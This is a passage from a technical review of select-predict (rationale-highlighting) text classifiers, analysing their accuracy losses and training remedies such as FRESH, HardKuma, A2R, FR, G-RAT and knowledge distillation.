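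The table below reproduces their percentages. The figures in brackets are recalculated from the scores reported by Bastings and colleagues for SST-5 and by Jain and colleagues for the other datasets, where those papers tested the same design on the same data.

| Dataset | Lei and colleagues | HardKuma | FRESH |
|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 | 22.65 (160) | 3.31 (300) | 90.0 (90) |
| SST-3 | 7.09 | 0 | 17.82 |
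| SST-5 | 9.85 (9.85) | 2.97 (2.97) | 13.45 |
| AG News | 33.33 (33.33) | 199.02 (283) | 50.0 (50) |
| IMDB | 22.23 | 12.63 | 14.66 |
| Evidence Inference | 36.59 (74.1) | 85.19 (85.19) | 9.76 (18.5) |
| MultiRC | 31.43 (12.5) | 75.0 (75) | 0.0 (3.1) |
| Movies | 160.0 (160) | no result | 20.0 (20) |
| Beer | 37.93 | 13.64 | no result |

Nine of the 16 entries that can be checked this way match the published scores, and seven do not. On Evidence Inference and MultiRC, only the HardKuma entries match. The FRESH entry for Evidence Inference is 9.76%, about half the 18.5% calculated from Jain and colleagues' scores. Jain and colleagues posted only one version of their preprint, labelled as the final text for the ACL 2020 conference, so a later correction to their scores does not explain the difference.

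The mismatched entries probably come from Jacovi and Goldberg's own runs, but this is inferred from arithmetic because they don't list the scores behind their percentages. On Evidence Inference, the reported 36.59 and 9.76 are exactly the percentage increases in error (one minus the score) when a full-text score of 0.59 falls to 0.44 and 0.55. On MultiRC, 31.43 and 0.0 fit a full-text score of 0.65 and select-predict scores of 0.54 and 0.65. Jain and colleagues report different full-text scores, 0.73 on Evidence Inference and 0.68 on MultiRC.

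If this is right, single rows of the table mix different full-text models, and the percentages can rank two classifiers in the wrong order. On Evidence Inference, HardKuma has an increase of 85% and the design of Lei and colleagues an increase of 37%, but their scores would be 0.50 and 0.44. HardKuma would then have the larger increase, despite its higher score, only because its full-text model was better.

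The first row is even easier to misread because its percentages are relative to full-text models with different error rates, one almost twice the other. On SST-2, the error increase is 90% for FRESH and 3.31% for HardKuma, a 27-fold difference. FRESH's error rises from 10% to 19%. The entries for the two jointly trained models are consistent with a full-text error of 18.1%, which rises to 22.2% for the design of Lei and colleagues and to 18.7% for HardKuma. By this reconstruction, HardKuma and FRESH both misclassify about 19% of sentences.

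Highlight length also varies. Jacovi and Goldberg used the lengths set in earlier papers, or 20% of the text where none was set. The SST-5 entries for the two jointly trained models come from an experiment by Bastings and colleagues that highlighted about 40% of the words. That experiment did not include FRESH, so the FRESH entry for SST-5 probably uses 20%, or half as much text.

The beer column measures error in numerical ratings rather than the share of wrong classes. Its entries fit an increase in mean squared error from 0.0087 to 0.0120 for the design of Lei and colleagues and from 0.0088 to 0.0100 for HardKuma. Bastings and colleagues list both starting values as full-text errors. If we take square roots and convert to a five-star scale, the typical error would grow from about 0.47 stars to 0.55 with the design of Lei and colleagues and to 0.50 with HardKuma, so HardKuma's 14% increase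 in squared error amounts to about 0.03 stars.

Averaging each column would make the comparison less reliable, because a single dataset supplies between 42% and 51% of each column's total: Movies for the design of Lei and colleagues, AG News for HardKuma and SST-2 for FRESH.

The table supports the claim for which Jacovi and Goldberg compiled it. Of its 25 entries, 23 are above zero and two are zero. Predicting from selected words almost always increased the error, across architectures, datasets and highlight lengths. Measuring the size of the increase requires experiments with matched models.

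### The pattern across tasks

The FRESH results are the most suitable for comparing tasks, because the same method worked reasonably well on all five datasets. The table lists FRESH's losses with the average length of the texts and the number of words given to the predictor. The brackets show how much rounding to two decimals could change each loss.

| Dataset | Words in the text | Words in the highlight | Accuracy loss in points |
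|---|---|---|---|
| SST | 17 | 3 | 9 (8–10) |
| AG News | 30 | 6 | 3 (2–4) |
| Trial abstracts | 349 | 35 | 5 (4–6) |
| MultiRC | 297 | 59 | 1 (0–2) |
| Movies | 728 | 218 | 1 (0–2) |

The loss mostly shrinks as the number of selected words grows, except on AG News. The share of the text selected matters less on its own. With 20% highlights, models lost 9 points on SST, 3 on AG News and 1 on MultiRC. A highlight covering a fifth of a sentence can easily omit a "not" or a "but" that reverses its meaning, while a fifth of a long text is a whole paragraph. Identifying a topic seems to take fewer words than identifying sentiment, which would explain the smaller loss on AG News.

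Five datasets are too few to separate the effect of text length from that of the kind of task. Two of the five losses are also doubtful, because the full-text model was weak on MultiRC and the printed mean for the trial abstracts may be wrong. Rounding matters most for the smallest losses, and it makes it unclear whether FRESH lost anything on Movies and MultiRC.

The age of the encoders also limits the results. A newer encoder would probably raise both scores, but the gap between them could narrow if the predictor learned to use a few words better, or widen if the full-text model learned to combine evidence from distant parts of a text, which the models of 2020 apparently did not do on MultiRC. Losses can also vary widely with the same encoder. On SST, two experiments with BERT and the same highlight length found losses of 9 and 2.4 points. Question answering and trial reports have no second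 matched experiment, so their losses of 1 and 5 points are best treated as provisional.

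## Loss caused by reading less text

The simplest reason for an accuracy loss is that the highlight leaves out words that the class depends on. Some of this loss may be unavoidable at a given highlight length, and a selector that picks the wrong words adds more.

### The best possible predictor

A select-predict classifier takes in a whole text and outputs a class, so it is itself a whole-text classifier. The best whole-text classifier therefore scores at least as high as the best select-predict classifier, whatever the highlight length.

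For accuracy, this bound has a short formula. The best possible predictor outputs the most probable class given the words it receives. If x is the text, h the highlight, y a class and E the average over all texts, then

E[max_y P(y | h)] ≤ E[max_y P(y | x)]

The best accuracy achievable from the highlight is at most the best achievable from the full text. Suppose a selector passes on only the word "disappointed" from each of a hundred film reviews, 80 negative ones and 20 positive ones whose writers were "not disappointed". The best predictor outputs "negative" every time and makes 20 errors, which a reader of the full reviews could avoid. The two accuracies are equal if all texts with the same highlight also have the same most probable class. Here the selector could achieve that by also passing on "not".

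The general rule behind the bound is the data processing inequality. *Divergence, Entropy, Information* (2017), an introduction to information theory, explains that processing an observation can make it easier to use but cannot add information about what is being predicted.

The bound assumes that the selector has no information about the label beyond the text. An annotator who knows the correct class can mark words that point to it even if the full text is ambiguous. The bound also does not specify how a highlight preserves accuracy. Jethani, Sudarshan and colleagues (2021) show in *Have We Learned to Explain?* that a jointly trained selector can encode a prediction in its choice of words.

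### Why trained models can do better with less text

Jain and colleagues call their full-text scores an upper bound on performance, but the bound applies only to the best possible classifiers. A trained model is usually worse. It may fail to find the relevant sentence among three hundred words, yet classify the text correctly once the other sentences are removed.

*A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints* (2020) measures only the information that a predictor with limited computation can use. An encrypted message may contain an enemy's plans, but they are useless to someone who cannot decrypt it. Decryption makes the plans usable without adding new information, so the data processing inequality does not hold for usable information. Similarly, a selector that removes irrelevant sentences can make the relevant information easier for the predictor to use.

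Carton, Kanoria and Tan (2021), in *What to Learn, and How*, measured such a gain on MultiRC. Their BERT model, trained on full passages, classified 68.1% of the proposed answers correctly. Without retraining, it reached 73.9% when they deleted everything except the question, the answer and the sentences that people had marked as evidence. The model had never seen human highlights in training, so it could not have learned to exploit hints in how people mark text. The gain therefore probably comes from removing distracting text.

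The six-point gain is a net figure, because removing text also caused errors. With human highlights, the model got 26% of the answers wrong, and it would have got 27% of those right from the full passage. Hiding the unmarked text therefore corrected about 13 answers in every hundred and made about 7 wrong. Even well-chosen highlights can leave out text the model was using.

### Evidence in one phrase or in several sentences

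A film reviewer may call a film dull in the first paragraph, complain about the acting in the third and advise readers to stay at home in the last. Any one of these remarks is enough to identify the review as negative. This helps explain how Dai and Goebel could keep almost the same accuracy on IMDB using a tenth of the words.

In a MultiRC passage used by Carton and colleagues (2021), Susan wants a birthday party and calls all of her friends. We learn in the next sentence that she has five. Several sentences follow about which friend is ill, which is going out of town and which might come. The question is how many people Susan called. A highlight needs both the sentence about calling all of her friends and the one about having five, since neither answers the question alone. A select-predict classifier trained without human highlights did not select the word "five" and rejected the correct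 answer. It accepted that answer when given the human highlight.

Carton, Rathore and Tan (2020) tested for this difference in *Evaluating and Characterizing Human Rationales*, using six datasets with human highlights. They deleted a growing share of the highlighted words at random and measured how much a RoBERTa model's confidence in its original prediction fell. Confidence fell slowly on Movies, SST and WikiAttack, a set of Wikipedia comments that may contain personal attacks. It fell quickly on MultiRC, on FEVER, where the model checks a claim against a Wikipedia passage, and on E-SNLI, where it decides whether one sentence supports, contradicts or is neutral toward another.

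A slow fall in confidence could mean that the highlighted words repeat the same evidence or that many of them are irrelevant. To tell these apart, Carton and colleagues added the deleted words back to the unhighlighted text and ran the model on that instead. On the reviews and the Wikipedia comments, a few returned words restored much of the model's confidence, so they carried evidence on their own. On E-SNLI and, for the most part, MultiRC, confidence returned slowly, which suggests that the words had to be read together. Carton and colleagues note that, with only six datasets, this difference could also come from the instructions that annotators received.

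Leaving out evidence is usually worse than including irrelevant words. In a similar experiment on MultiRC, Carton and colleagues (2021) found that human highlights remained better than the full passage until about 40% of their words were missing. Adding the same number of irrelevant words did much less harm. On FEVER and E-SNLI, the highlights had to keep more than 90% of their words to remain better than the full text. It is therefore safer for a selector to choose too many words than too few, within the length limit.

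Even for reviews, a highlight can be too short. *Are Shortest Rationales the Best Explanations for Human Understanding?* (2022) asked people to guess a model's prediction for film reviews from highlights of different lengths. When highlights covered 10% of the text, people guessed correctly 61% of the time with the model's highlights and 63% with random ones. Their accuracy levelled off only at around 40% of the text. Since the model's prediction may be wrong, these figures aren't directly comparable with accuracy on the correct labels.

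A single length limit also suits some texts better than others. *Flexible Instance-Specific Rationalization of NLP Models* (2021) let the highlight length vary between texts, up to the fixed lengths used by Jain and colleagues. Most MultiRC passages and trial reports needed less than the limit. In one setting on MultiRC, the highlights were about 20 tokens shorter on average. Since no highlight could exceed the limit, the experiment cannot show how many texts needed more.

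### The selector as an imperfect summariser

Jacovi and Goldberg argue that readers can understand a highlight either as evidence, picked to support a decision already made, or as a summary, chosen before the decision so that someone can decide without reading the rest. Only the summary fits the official order of steps in a select-predict classifier, where the predictor decides after the selection. They therefore attribute the accuracy loss to the selector being an imperfect summariser. They add that a summary may not be relevant for some tasks, such as deciding whether one sentence follows from another, where a small detail that a summary would drop can change the answer.

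People normally read the whole text, decide, and then mark the evidence for their decision. As with a heatmap, the marking comes too late to affect the decision, so people lose no accuracy by highlighting their reasons. Jacovi and Goldberg compare classifiers that predict from highlighted text with people, which makes the classifiers' loss of accuracy look like a defect. A fair comparison would ask people to classify a text after seeing only a highlight.

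In the study by Jain and colleagues, crowdworkers classified texts from highlights of roughly equal length. The table shows the share they classified correctly.

| Source of the highlight | Movies | MultiRC |
|---|---|---|
| Passages marked by people | 99% | 87% |
| FRESH, unbroken | 92% | 69% |
| Lei and colleagues, unbroken | 88% | 57% |
| Random, unbroken | 84% | 65% |
| Random, scattered words | 65% | 58% |

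On Movies, people who read only human highlights came within one point of perfect accuracy, so a well-chosen third of a review is enough. Jain and colleagues did not test people on the full texts, so it is unclear how many of people's errors on MultiRC came from missing evidence and how many from hard questions or wrong labels. People might well lose some accuracy on MultiRC when deciding from a highlight, as the classifiers do.

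The length limit cannot explain the gap between human and FRESH highlights on MultiRC, because both were about equally long. People also seem to have noticed that something was missing from the FRESH highlights. On a scale from 1 to 4, their average confidence was 3.50 with human highlights, 2.78 with unbroken FRESH highlights and 2.85 with random stretches of text.

Lei and colleagues applied their design to AskUbuntu, a help forum for the Ubuntu operating system, where the model ranks 20 candidate questions by their similarity to a given question. The score is mean average precision (MAP), which is higher when the similar questions are near the top. MAP on the test questions rose from 53.0 with the full body of each question to 55.6 with highlights containing about a third of the words. Lei and colleagues explain that question bodies are often long and full of irrelevant details.

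This comparison isn't quite fair, because the selector could also pick words from the question's title, which the body-only model did not receive. Titles alone scored 60.0 with 10.1% of the words, while the best highlights of similar length, with 11.6% of the words, scored 54.6. A tenth of the text was thus more than enough for this task, but the selector's highlights were less useful for classification than the titles people wrote for their own questions.

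### Models that receive only human highlights

If people can choose good highlights, testing a model that reads only those highlights should show how much accuracy a better selector could recover. Carton and colleagues (2020) compared three versions of RoBERTa: one trained and tested on full texts, one trained on full texts but tested on human highlights, and one trained and tested on human highlights. In four of the six datasets, at least one of the highlight versions outperformed the full-text version, which they had expected to do best.

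Human highlights worked well on FEVER, MultiRC and Movies. On E-SNLI, a model trained on full texts was much less accurate when given only the highlights, but a model trained on highlights exceeded full-text accuracy. This suggests that the unfamiliar input caused the errors, although the highlights may also have revealed the label. The highlights lowered accuracy on SST and WikiAttack. For SST, Carton and colleagues derived the highlights by a rule from sentiment ratings of individual phrases, and nobody marked reasons in the sentences, so the result does not show that highlighting works poorly on short sentences.

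Human highlights can also leave out essential information. In one FEVER example, the claim is that the album *No Way Out* came out in 1997. The highlight omitted the album's title, and without it the model's confidence in its original prediction fell almost to zero. A reader who has just seen the title may not think to mark it, but a predictor that receives only the highlighted words then has nothing to identify what came out that year.

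When a classifier reads only highlighted text, its confidence is a poor substitute for measured accuracy. Researchers often judge a highlight by its sufficiency, which compares the model's confidence with and without the rest of the text. Carton and colleagues found that human highlights had similar sufficiency on MultiRC and SST, yet raised accuracy on MultiRC and lowered it on SST.

Kamp, Beinborn and Fokkens (2025), in *Learning from Sufficient Rationales*, suggest interpreting the same quantity as the impact of the context instead. In one positive SST sentence, the model gave the correct class a probability of 0.8 from the words "the greatest family-oriented" alone and 0.6 from the complete sentence, so the rest of the sentence made it less certain. Across their tasks, human highlights tended to lower the confidence of BERT and raise that of ModernBERT, a newer model of similar size,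 so how much information a highlight seems to lack depends partly on the model.

Kamp and colleagues also found that predictions were mostly more accurate on the texts where the context had the greatest impact. The way they measured impact may partly explain this. If they computed it for the correct class, as in their SST example, it can be large only when the full-text model gives that class a high probability.

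### Finding the source of the loss

A developer can find out whether to blame the selector by training a new predictor on human highlights of the same length as the selector's. Let F be the full-text score, S the select-predict classifier's score and A the new predictor's score on human highlights for the test texts. The loss then splits into two parts:

F − S = (F − A) + (A − S)

Testing a classifier on human highlights of the same length as the selector's helps show where the loss comes from. If its accuracy is close to the full-text model's, the loss comes from the selector choosing poor highlights. If its accuracy is close to what it achieves with the selector's highlights, either the highlights are too short or the task needs more of the text than any highlight of that length can hold. Repeating the test with longer highlights helps separate these two explanations. If its accuracy is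 higher than the full-text model's, the human highlights have removed distractions or revealed the label.

Carton and colleagues (2021) came close to running this test. They trained one select-predict classifier with only the class labels and another that also learned to imitate human highlights. They then gave each predictor the human highlights instead of the text its selector had chosen. The table shows accuracy in percent.

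| Dataset | Full text | Labels only, own highlights | Labels only, human highlights | Imitation, own highlights | Imitation, human highlights |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MultiRC | 68.1 | 67.2 | 71.2 | 67.0 | 70.8 |
| FEVER | 90.2 | 88.3 | 88.7 | 90.7 | 91.1 |
| E-SNLI | 89.7 | 88.9 | 85.0 | 87.8 | 89.4 |

On MultiRC, the loss clearly comes from the selector. Only 18.5% of the words selected by the labels-only classifier were in the human highlights, compared with about 15% for a random selection. Judging by its precision and recall, it also selected about one and a half times as many words as people did, so selecting more text did not make up for selecting poorly. The imitating selector found 52.9% of the words people marked, less than the roughly 60% that a highlight needed to beat the full passage in the deletion experiment. This is consistent with its lack of improvement.

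The new predictor matters on FEVER because the labels-only predictor had trained on a different kind of highlight and could not make full use of human ones. Giving it human highlights recovered only 0.4 of the 1.9 points lost. Reading less text does not explain the remaining loss, since the imitating classifier beat the full-text model even with highlights it chose itself.

The test is unreliable on E-SNLI because human highlights can reveal the label. Annotators received different instructions for different classes, and their highlights cover close to 40% of the words when one sentence supports the other but only 16% when the pair is neutral. A predictor can therefore learn to infer the class from the highlight's length. When Carton and colleagues trained a model on both full texts and human highlights, its accuracy on the highlights was close to 100%, which they attribute to such clues.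 A simple check is to predict the class from the highlight's length alone. If that works, A is probably too high and the test will overstate the loss caused by the selector.

Carton and colleagues suggest running the test both with and without training on human highlights. A model without this training may do badly because the shortened texts are unfamiliar, while a model with it may use leaked labels, so the true value probably lies between the two results. Human highlights that omit essential words, such as the album's title, also lower A and can make the length limit look worse than it is.

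Jain and colleagues left the trial abstracts out of their crowdworker study because judging them requires expert knowledge, so there is no such breakdown for the medical losses. A developer could still run the test on these abstracts, since people have marked the evidence in them.

The loss attributed to the selector, A − S, also includes any loss that occurs because joint training made the predictor worse. To separate the two, the developer can keep the trained selector and train a new predictor on its highlights. If the score rises to A, the highlights contained enough information and the original predictor had failed to learn from them.

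## Loss caused by training, and methods that reduce it

A select-predict classifier can also lose accuracy because training fails to find good highlights, even when the texts contain them. In joint training, the only signal is the class labels, which show whether the predictor's answer was right but not which words it should have received. The selector learns which words are useful from how well the predictor does with them, while the predictor can only learn to use the words it receives. Dai and Goebel call this a "chicken and egg" problem. Neither component works well at first, so accidents early in training can determine what both learn.

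### How a run settles on poor words

Liu, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *FR*, give an example from beer reviews rated for smell. One negative review contains the phrase "stale cereal grains dominate" and uses hyphens to set off its headings. After joint training, the selector highlighted a single hyphen, and the predictor correctly output "negative". A run can end up there in four steps:

1. The untrained selector picks words more or less at random and happens to pick hyphens from some negative reviews.
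2. The predictor learns to output "negative" whenever it receives a hyphen.
3. When the selector tries "stale" instead, the predictor does worse, because it has hardly seen that word.
4. Training therefore makes the selector pick hyphens from negative reviews more often, which gives the predictor more examples of the same kind.

This outcome is usually called degeneration. In *Understanding Interlocking Dynamics of Cooperative Rationalization*, Yu, Zhang and colleagues use the term interlocking to describe how each component keeps the other from improving. Their example is a text of two sentences, in which the first is more informative. The table shows the loss, which training is meant to minimize, for each combination.

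| | Predictor has learned sentence 1 | Predictor has learned sentence 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Selector picks sentence 1 | 1 | 10 |
| Selector picks sentence 2 | 20 | 2 |

Suppose a run starts with both components using sentence 2, with a loss of 2. If only the selector switches to sentence 1, the loss rises to 10. If only the predictor switches, it rises to 20. Both would have to switch together to reach the lowest loss, which is 1.

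Switching gradually doesn't help either. Let p be the probability that the selector picks sentence 1. The expected loss is 2 + 8p with a predictor that has learned sentence 2, and 20 − 19p with one that has learned sentence 1. Even with the better predictor at each value of p, the loss rises from 2 at p = 0 to about 7.3 at p = 2/3 before falling to 1 at p = 1. Training takes small steps that reduce the loss, so it stays at p = 0.

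Yu and colleagues prove that the loss has this shape in general. For any fixed predictor, the expected loss is a straight line in the selection probabilities. Using the best predictor for each set of probabilities means taking the lowest of these lines at each point, which produces a concave curve, one that bulges upward. Its low points are at the ends, where the selector always makes the same choice, and even a poor choice can be a low point.

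Yu and colleagues caused interlocking on purpose to measure how much it lowers accuracy. They first trained the predictor only on the first sentence of each beer review, which is usually about the beer's look, for up to 20 epochs (passes through the training data). They then started joint training to predict the rating for smell or palate. With ordinary training, the same design classified 84.2% of reviews correctly for smell and 83.8% for palate. When joint training followed 20 epochs on first sentences, accuracy was 76.8% and 75.6%, and the selector picked the first sentence in 80.5% and 100% of the test reviews. Interlocking therefore lowered accuracy by 7 to 8 points, although the reviews still contained better sentences.

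The accuracy loss can also be too small to reveal the problem. In a second experiment, Yu and colleagues put a comma before most positive reviews and a full stop before most negative ones, so that the punctuation matched the label 80% of the time. For smell, the selector then picked the first sentence in 99.9% of the test reviews, but accuracy was 83.3%, less than one percentage point below ordinary training.

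### Training a selector that must keep or drop each word

Gradient-based training needs smooth changes, which an all-or-nothing choice of words does not provide. Averaging the loss over all possible selections would solve this, but a text of n words has 2ⁿ selections, more than 10¹⁸ for a sixty-word review.

Lei and colleagues used REINFORCE, a method that estimates the gradient from a few randomly drawn selections. If z is a selection, L(z) its loss and p(z | x) the probability that the selector assigns to it for text x, the method relies on the identity

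∇E[L(z)] = E[L(z) ∇log p(z | x)]

Here ∇ is the gradient with respect to the selector's parameters. The right-hand side is an average over randomly drawn selections, so training can approximate it by drawing some and computing the loss of each. This makes high-loss selections less likely relative to low-loss ones.

These estimates are correct on average but vary widely from draw to draw. The loss is a single number for the whole selection, so it doesn't show which words helped. If a draw contains "delicious" and eleven irrelevant words and its loss is low, the update favours all twelve. The effects of the irrelevant words cancel out only after many more draws. Jain and colleagues say the method has high variance and is particularly sensitive to its settings, which fits the wide spread between their runs on SST.

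HardKuma avoids REINFORCE by separating the randomness from the selector. For each word, the selector outputs two positive numbers, a and b. The program then draws a random number u between 0 and 1 and computes

k = (1 − (1 − u)^(1/b))^(1/a)

t = l + (r − l)k

h = min(1, max(0, t))

The first line turns u into a draw k from the Kumaraswamy distribution, which the method is named after. The other two lines do the stretching and rounding described earlier. With a = b = 0.5, l = −0.1 and r = 1.1, u = 0.1 gives h = 0, which drops the word, u = 0.9 gives h = 1, which keeps it, and u = 0.5 gives h = 0.575. About 16% of draws of h are exactly 0 and 21% are exactly 1.

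Since u doesn't depend on the selector, training can calculate how a slight change in a or b would change h, and therefore the loss. This information comes from draws between 0 and 1, because a slight change in a or b doesn't move a draw that was rounded to 0 or 1. Bastings and colleagues also derive a formula for the probability that h is exactly 0, which gives the expected number of selected words. Training can then adjust the length penalty automatically until that number reaches a chosen target. In the design of Lei and colleagues, a developer has to find suitable penalties by trial and error.

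Many later designs use Gumbel-Softmax instead. Dai and Goebel have the selector output two scores for word l: Z_{l,0} for dropping it and Z_{l,1} for keeping it. The program adds random noise G to each and computes

S_{l,i} = exp((Z_{l,i} + G_{l,i}) / τ) / Σ_{j=0,1} exp((Z_{l,j} + G_{l,j}) / τ)

The noise is −ln(−ln U), where U is a random number between 0 and 1. The selector keeps the word if S_{l,1} is larger than S_{l,0}, so the predictor receives either the whole word or nothing. Training computes the gradient as if S had been the selection, without the rounding. This shortcut is the "straight-through" in the method's full name, straight-through Gumbel-Softmax.

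The temperature τ controls how close S is to a definite choice. If the score for keeping a word, after noise is added, is 1 higher than the score for dropping it, S_{l,1} is 0.55 at a temperature of 5 and 0.99995 at a temperature of 0.1. High temperatures give steadier gradients but leave S far from the selector's actual choice. Dai and Goebel start at 5 and lower it to 0.1 during training.

Straight-through gradients vary less than REINFORCE gradients, but they are only approximate because they are computed for a partial selection that the predictor never received. Better gradients alone also can't prevent interlocking. Even with exact gradients, the loss curve would still have the bulge, and a run that started on the wrong side of it would still move to the wrong end of the curve.

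### Reducing the dependence between selector and predictor

FRESH removes the dependence by training in three separate steps. First, a full-text model scores the words. Jain and colleagues then either keep the highest-scoring words as highlights or train a selector to imitate that choice. Finally, a new predictor learns from the highlights. The full-text model uses every word, so it can't become dependent on a poor early selection, and the highlights don't change while the predictor learns from them. This helps explain FRESH's large lead over joint training on the trial abstracts. However, nothing the predictor learns can improve the selection, so the highlights are only as good as the word scores.

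A smaller change is to train part of the predictor in advance. Carton and colleagues (2021) trained the predictor's output layer on full texts before joint training and found that this made the model less likely to collapse onto poor selections.

Three other methods keep joint training but also use the full text during it. A2R, from Yu and colleagues, adds a second predictor that receives every word, weighted by the selector's probability of choosing it, so it can learn from words the selector rarely picks. The selector learns from the second predictor's loss and from a penalty on differences between the two predictors' outputs. The second predictor is used only in training, so the final prediction still depends only on the highlight.

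A2R helped in most of the deliberately misdirected runs. With 15 epochs of misdirected training on palate, it raised accuracy from 77.1% to 80.9%. With 20 epochs, it reached only 76.7% and still picked the first sentence in 97% of reviews.

Folded Rationalization (FR) uses one encoder for both the selector and the predictor, each with its own small output layer. Liu and colleagues noticed that the predictor learns faster than the selector and may fit random highlights before the selector has improved. In ordinary joint training, they got the best highlights when the predictor's learning rate, which sets the size of its training steps, was about a fifth of the selector's. Sharing an encoder makes both learn at the same speed. The encoder processes the full text to select the highlight, then processes only the highlight to make the prediction, so the explanation remains faithful.

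In the palate test where A2R failed, FR reached 83.1%. Liu and colleagues also prove that FR's predictor can't distinguish between uninformative highlights, so a hyphen could no longer indicate a negative review. The proof assumes a perfectly trained model, and they list this assumption as a limitation.

*Learning Robust Rationales for Model Explainability* (Hu and Yu, 2024) proposes G-RAT, which trains a separate full-text model alongside the classifier. The full-text model predicts a class and assigns a weight to each word. Early in training, the selector learns mainly to imitate these weights. The emphasis then shifts to the predictor, which learns to match the full-text model's class probabilities. Hu and Yu add noise to the word weights to make it harder for the selector to encode the class in the positions of the words it picks. As with A2R, the extra model is used only during training.

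The table shows accuracy in percent on ordinary beer reviews. Each study compared its method with its own version of the original joint training.

| Study and method | Look | Smell | Palate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yu and colleagues, joint training | 85.7 | 84.2 | 83.8 |
| Yu and colleagues, A2R | 86.3 | 84.9 | 84.0 |
| Liu and colleagues, joint training | 84.0 | 85.2 | 90.0 |
| Liu and colleagues, FR | 87.2 | 88.6 | 89.7 |
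| Hu and Yu, joint training | 85.6 | 84.8 | 77.2 |
| Hu and Yu, G-RAT | 88.4 | 87.8 | 88.3 |

A2R gained less than a point on each aspect, while FR and G-RAT gained about 3 points on look and smell. G-RAT gained 11 points on palate, mostly because its baseline, joint training, was weak. Joint training scored 77.2% on palate in Hu and Yu's version but 90.0% in Liu and colleagues' version, which is higher than G-RAT's score. How researchers implement and tune the same basic design can therefore matter more than which remedy they choose.

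FR did worse on hotel reviews. Its accuracy was 93.5% for location and 94.5% for service, while joint training reached 97.5% for each. These accuracies are all multiples of 0.5%, which suggests about 200 test reviews per aspect. The differences would then be about eight reviews for location and six for service. Hu and Yu report G-RAT accuracies within about one percentage point of their own joint-training results on all three hotel aspects.

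These methods are mainly designed to produce highlights that match the words people marked, and they improve that match more than they improve accuracy. On palate, for example, A2R raised the F1 score for the match from 51.0 to 58.0 but raised accuracy by only 0.2 points. None of the three main comparisons includes a full-text model, so they measure improvement over joint training but not the remaining accuracy loss.

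### Human highlights as a training signal

If people have marked the evidence in the training texts, the selector no longer has to learn from class labels alone. Carton and colleagues add a second term to the training loss:

loss = class loss + (λ / n) Σᵢ (selection loss for word i)

The selection loss measures how far the selector's choice for a word differs from the human marking, n is the number of words, and λ sets how much the markings count. The imitating classifier described earlier was trained this way. Compared with training on class labels alone, the added term raised accuracy by 2.4 points on FEVER, made almost no difference on MultiRC and lowered accuracy by about a point on E-SNLI.

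The best-known result from this study is a gain on MultiRC from 68.1% for the full-text model to 71.2%. But the predictor in that version receives the full passage, with a label on each word showing whether the selector chose it. Carton and colleagues call this technique importance embeddings and acknowledge that it gives only a weak guarantee that the predictor used the selected words. The result shows that human highlights can improve a full-text model, but it isn't an example of a select-predict classifier beating one.

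Two other changes in the same version would also work in a true select-predict classifier. One is to select whole sentences instead of single words. The other is to penalise the selector more for missing a marked word than for adding an unmarked one, because missing evidence had done more harm in Carton and colleagues' earlier tests. They trained 72 versions on MultiRC with different combinations of settings and estimated by regression that the heavier penalty added 1.7 points, whole sentences 1.5 and importance embeddings 1.2.

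These estimates suggest that a select-predict classifier could get some of the gain on MultiRC, but the main results don't include a score for one that combines both changes. The effects were small on FEVER, at 0.7 points for the heavier penalty and 0.1 for whole sentences.

Carton and colleagues also tried training the selector only on markings that were sufficient for a correct prediction. This lowered accuracy from 91.5% to 90.6% on FEVER and from 90.1% to 88.8% on E-SNLI, and made almost no difference on MultiRC. They suspect that discarding the other markings left the selector with too little training data.

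### Learning from a larger select-predict classifier

A trained select-predict classifier can also provide the missing signal. In knowledge distillation, a small model (the student) learns to imitate a larger one (the teacher). Dai and Goebel applied this to both components. The student's selector imitates the teacher's selection probabilities, and its predictor imitates the teacher's class probabilities. The student also continues to learn from the labels through ordinary joint training:

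loss = 0.3 × (joint training loss) + 0.7 × (imitation loss)

imitation loss = 0.5 Σ_l KL(S_l of teacher ‖ S_l of student) + τ² KL(Ŷ of teacher ‖ Ŷ of student)

KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when two probability distributions are identical and grows as they become more different. S_l contains the selection probabilities for word l, and Ŷ contains the class probabilities. The teacher uses the same temperature τ as the selector, so the teacher's selections start out soft and become more definite during training.

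Dai and Goebel tested the method on IMDB and on two collections of small photographs, CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. For the photographs they used ViT, an encoder that divides an image into patches and processes them much as BERT processes words. The selector could pass on about 10% of the tokens in a review or 15% of an image's 196 patches (about 29). The table shows mean accuracy in percent over ten seeds.

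| Task | Encoder | Full input | Select-predict | Accuracy loss | Select-predict with teacher |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IMDB | BERT Base | 91.4 | 91.2 | 0.2 | – |
| IMDB | BERT Small | 88.9 | 88.1 | 0.8 | 90.6 |
| IMDB | BERT Mini | 87.7 | 86.3 | 1.4 | 89.2 |
| CIFAR-10 | ViT Base | 98.4 | 96.4 | 2.0 | – |
| CIFAR-10 | ViT Small | 98.1 | 88.9 | 9.2 | 96.8 |
| CIFAR-10 | ViT Tiny | 96.8 | 79.7 | 17.1 | 93.6 |
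| CIFAR-100 | ViT Base | 94.7 | 83.0 | 11.7 | – |
| CIFAR-100 | ViT Small | 94.4 | 77.9 | 16.5 | 84.5 |
| CIFAR-100 | ViT Tiny | 90.3 | 64.5 | 25.8 | 77.7 |

Smaller encoders lost more accuracy in all three tasks. On complete CIFAR-10 images, ViT Small reached 98.1% accuracy and ViT Base 98.4%, but the gap grew to 7.5 points when the predictor received only selected patches. An encoder's ability to classify images is therefore not enough for it to learn from class labels alone which patches matter.

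The loss was also larger on the harder task. With the same share of patches, ViT Base lost 2.0 points on CIFAR-10, which has 10 classes, and 11.7 on CIFAR-100, for which Dai and Goebel used the 20 broad classes rather than the 100 narrow ones. These results come from images, so they support the general pattern but can't be used to predict the size of the loss on a harder text task.

On CIFAR-10, the ViT Small student recovered 7.9 of the 9.2 points lost, with the same encoder and about the same number of patches, so those points were lost because of training and not because the highlight was too short. ViT Tiny recovered 13.9 of 17.1 points. On CIFAR-100, the students recovered 6.6 of 16.5 points and 13.2 of 25.8. The remaining loss could come from the length limit or from further training problems, which the experiment can't separate.

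A longer highlight could also raise accuracy, but it required many more patches. Without a teacher, ViT Small and ViT Tiny both needed 45% of the patches to reach 96.6% and 93.5% respectively on CIFAR-10. With a teacher, both were slightly more accurate using 15%. Accuracy also varied less between runs, and the standard deviation for ViT Tiny fell from 5.4 points to 0.3.

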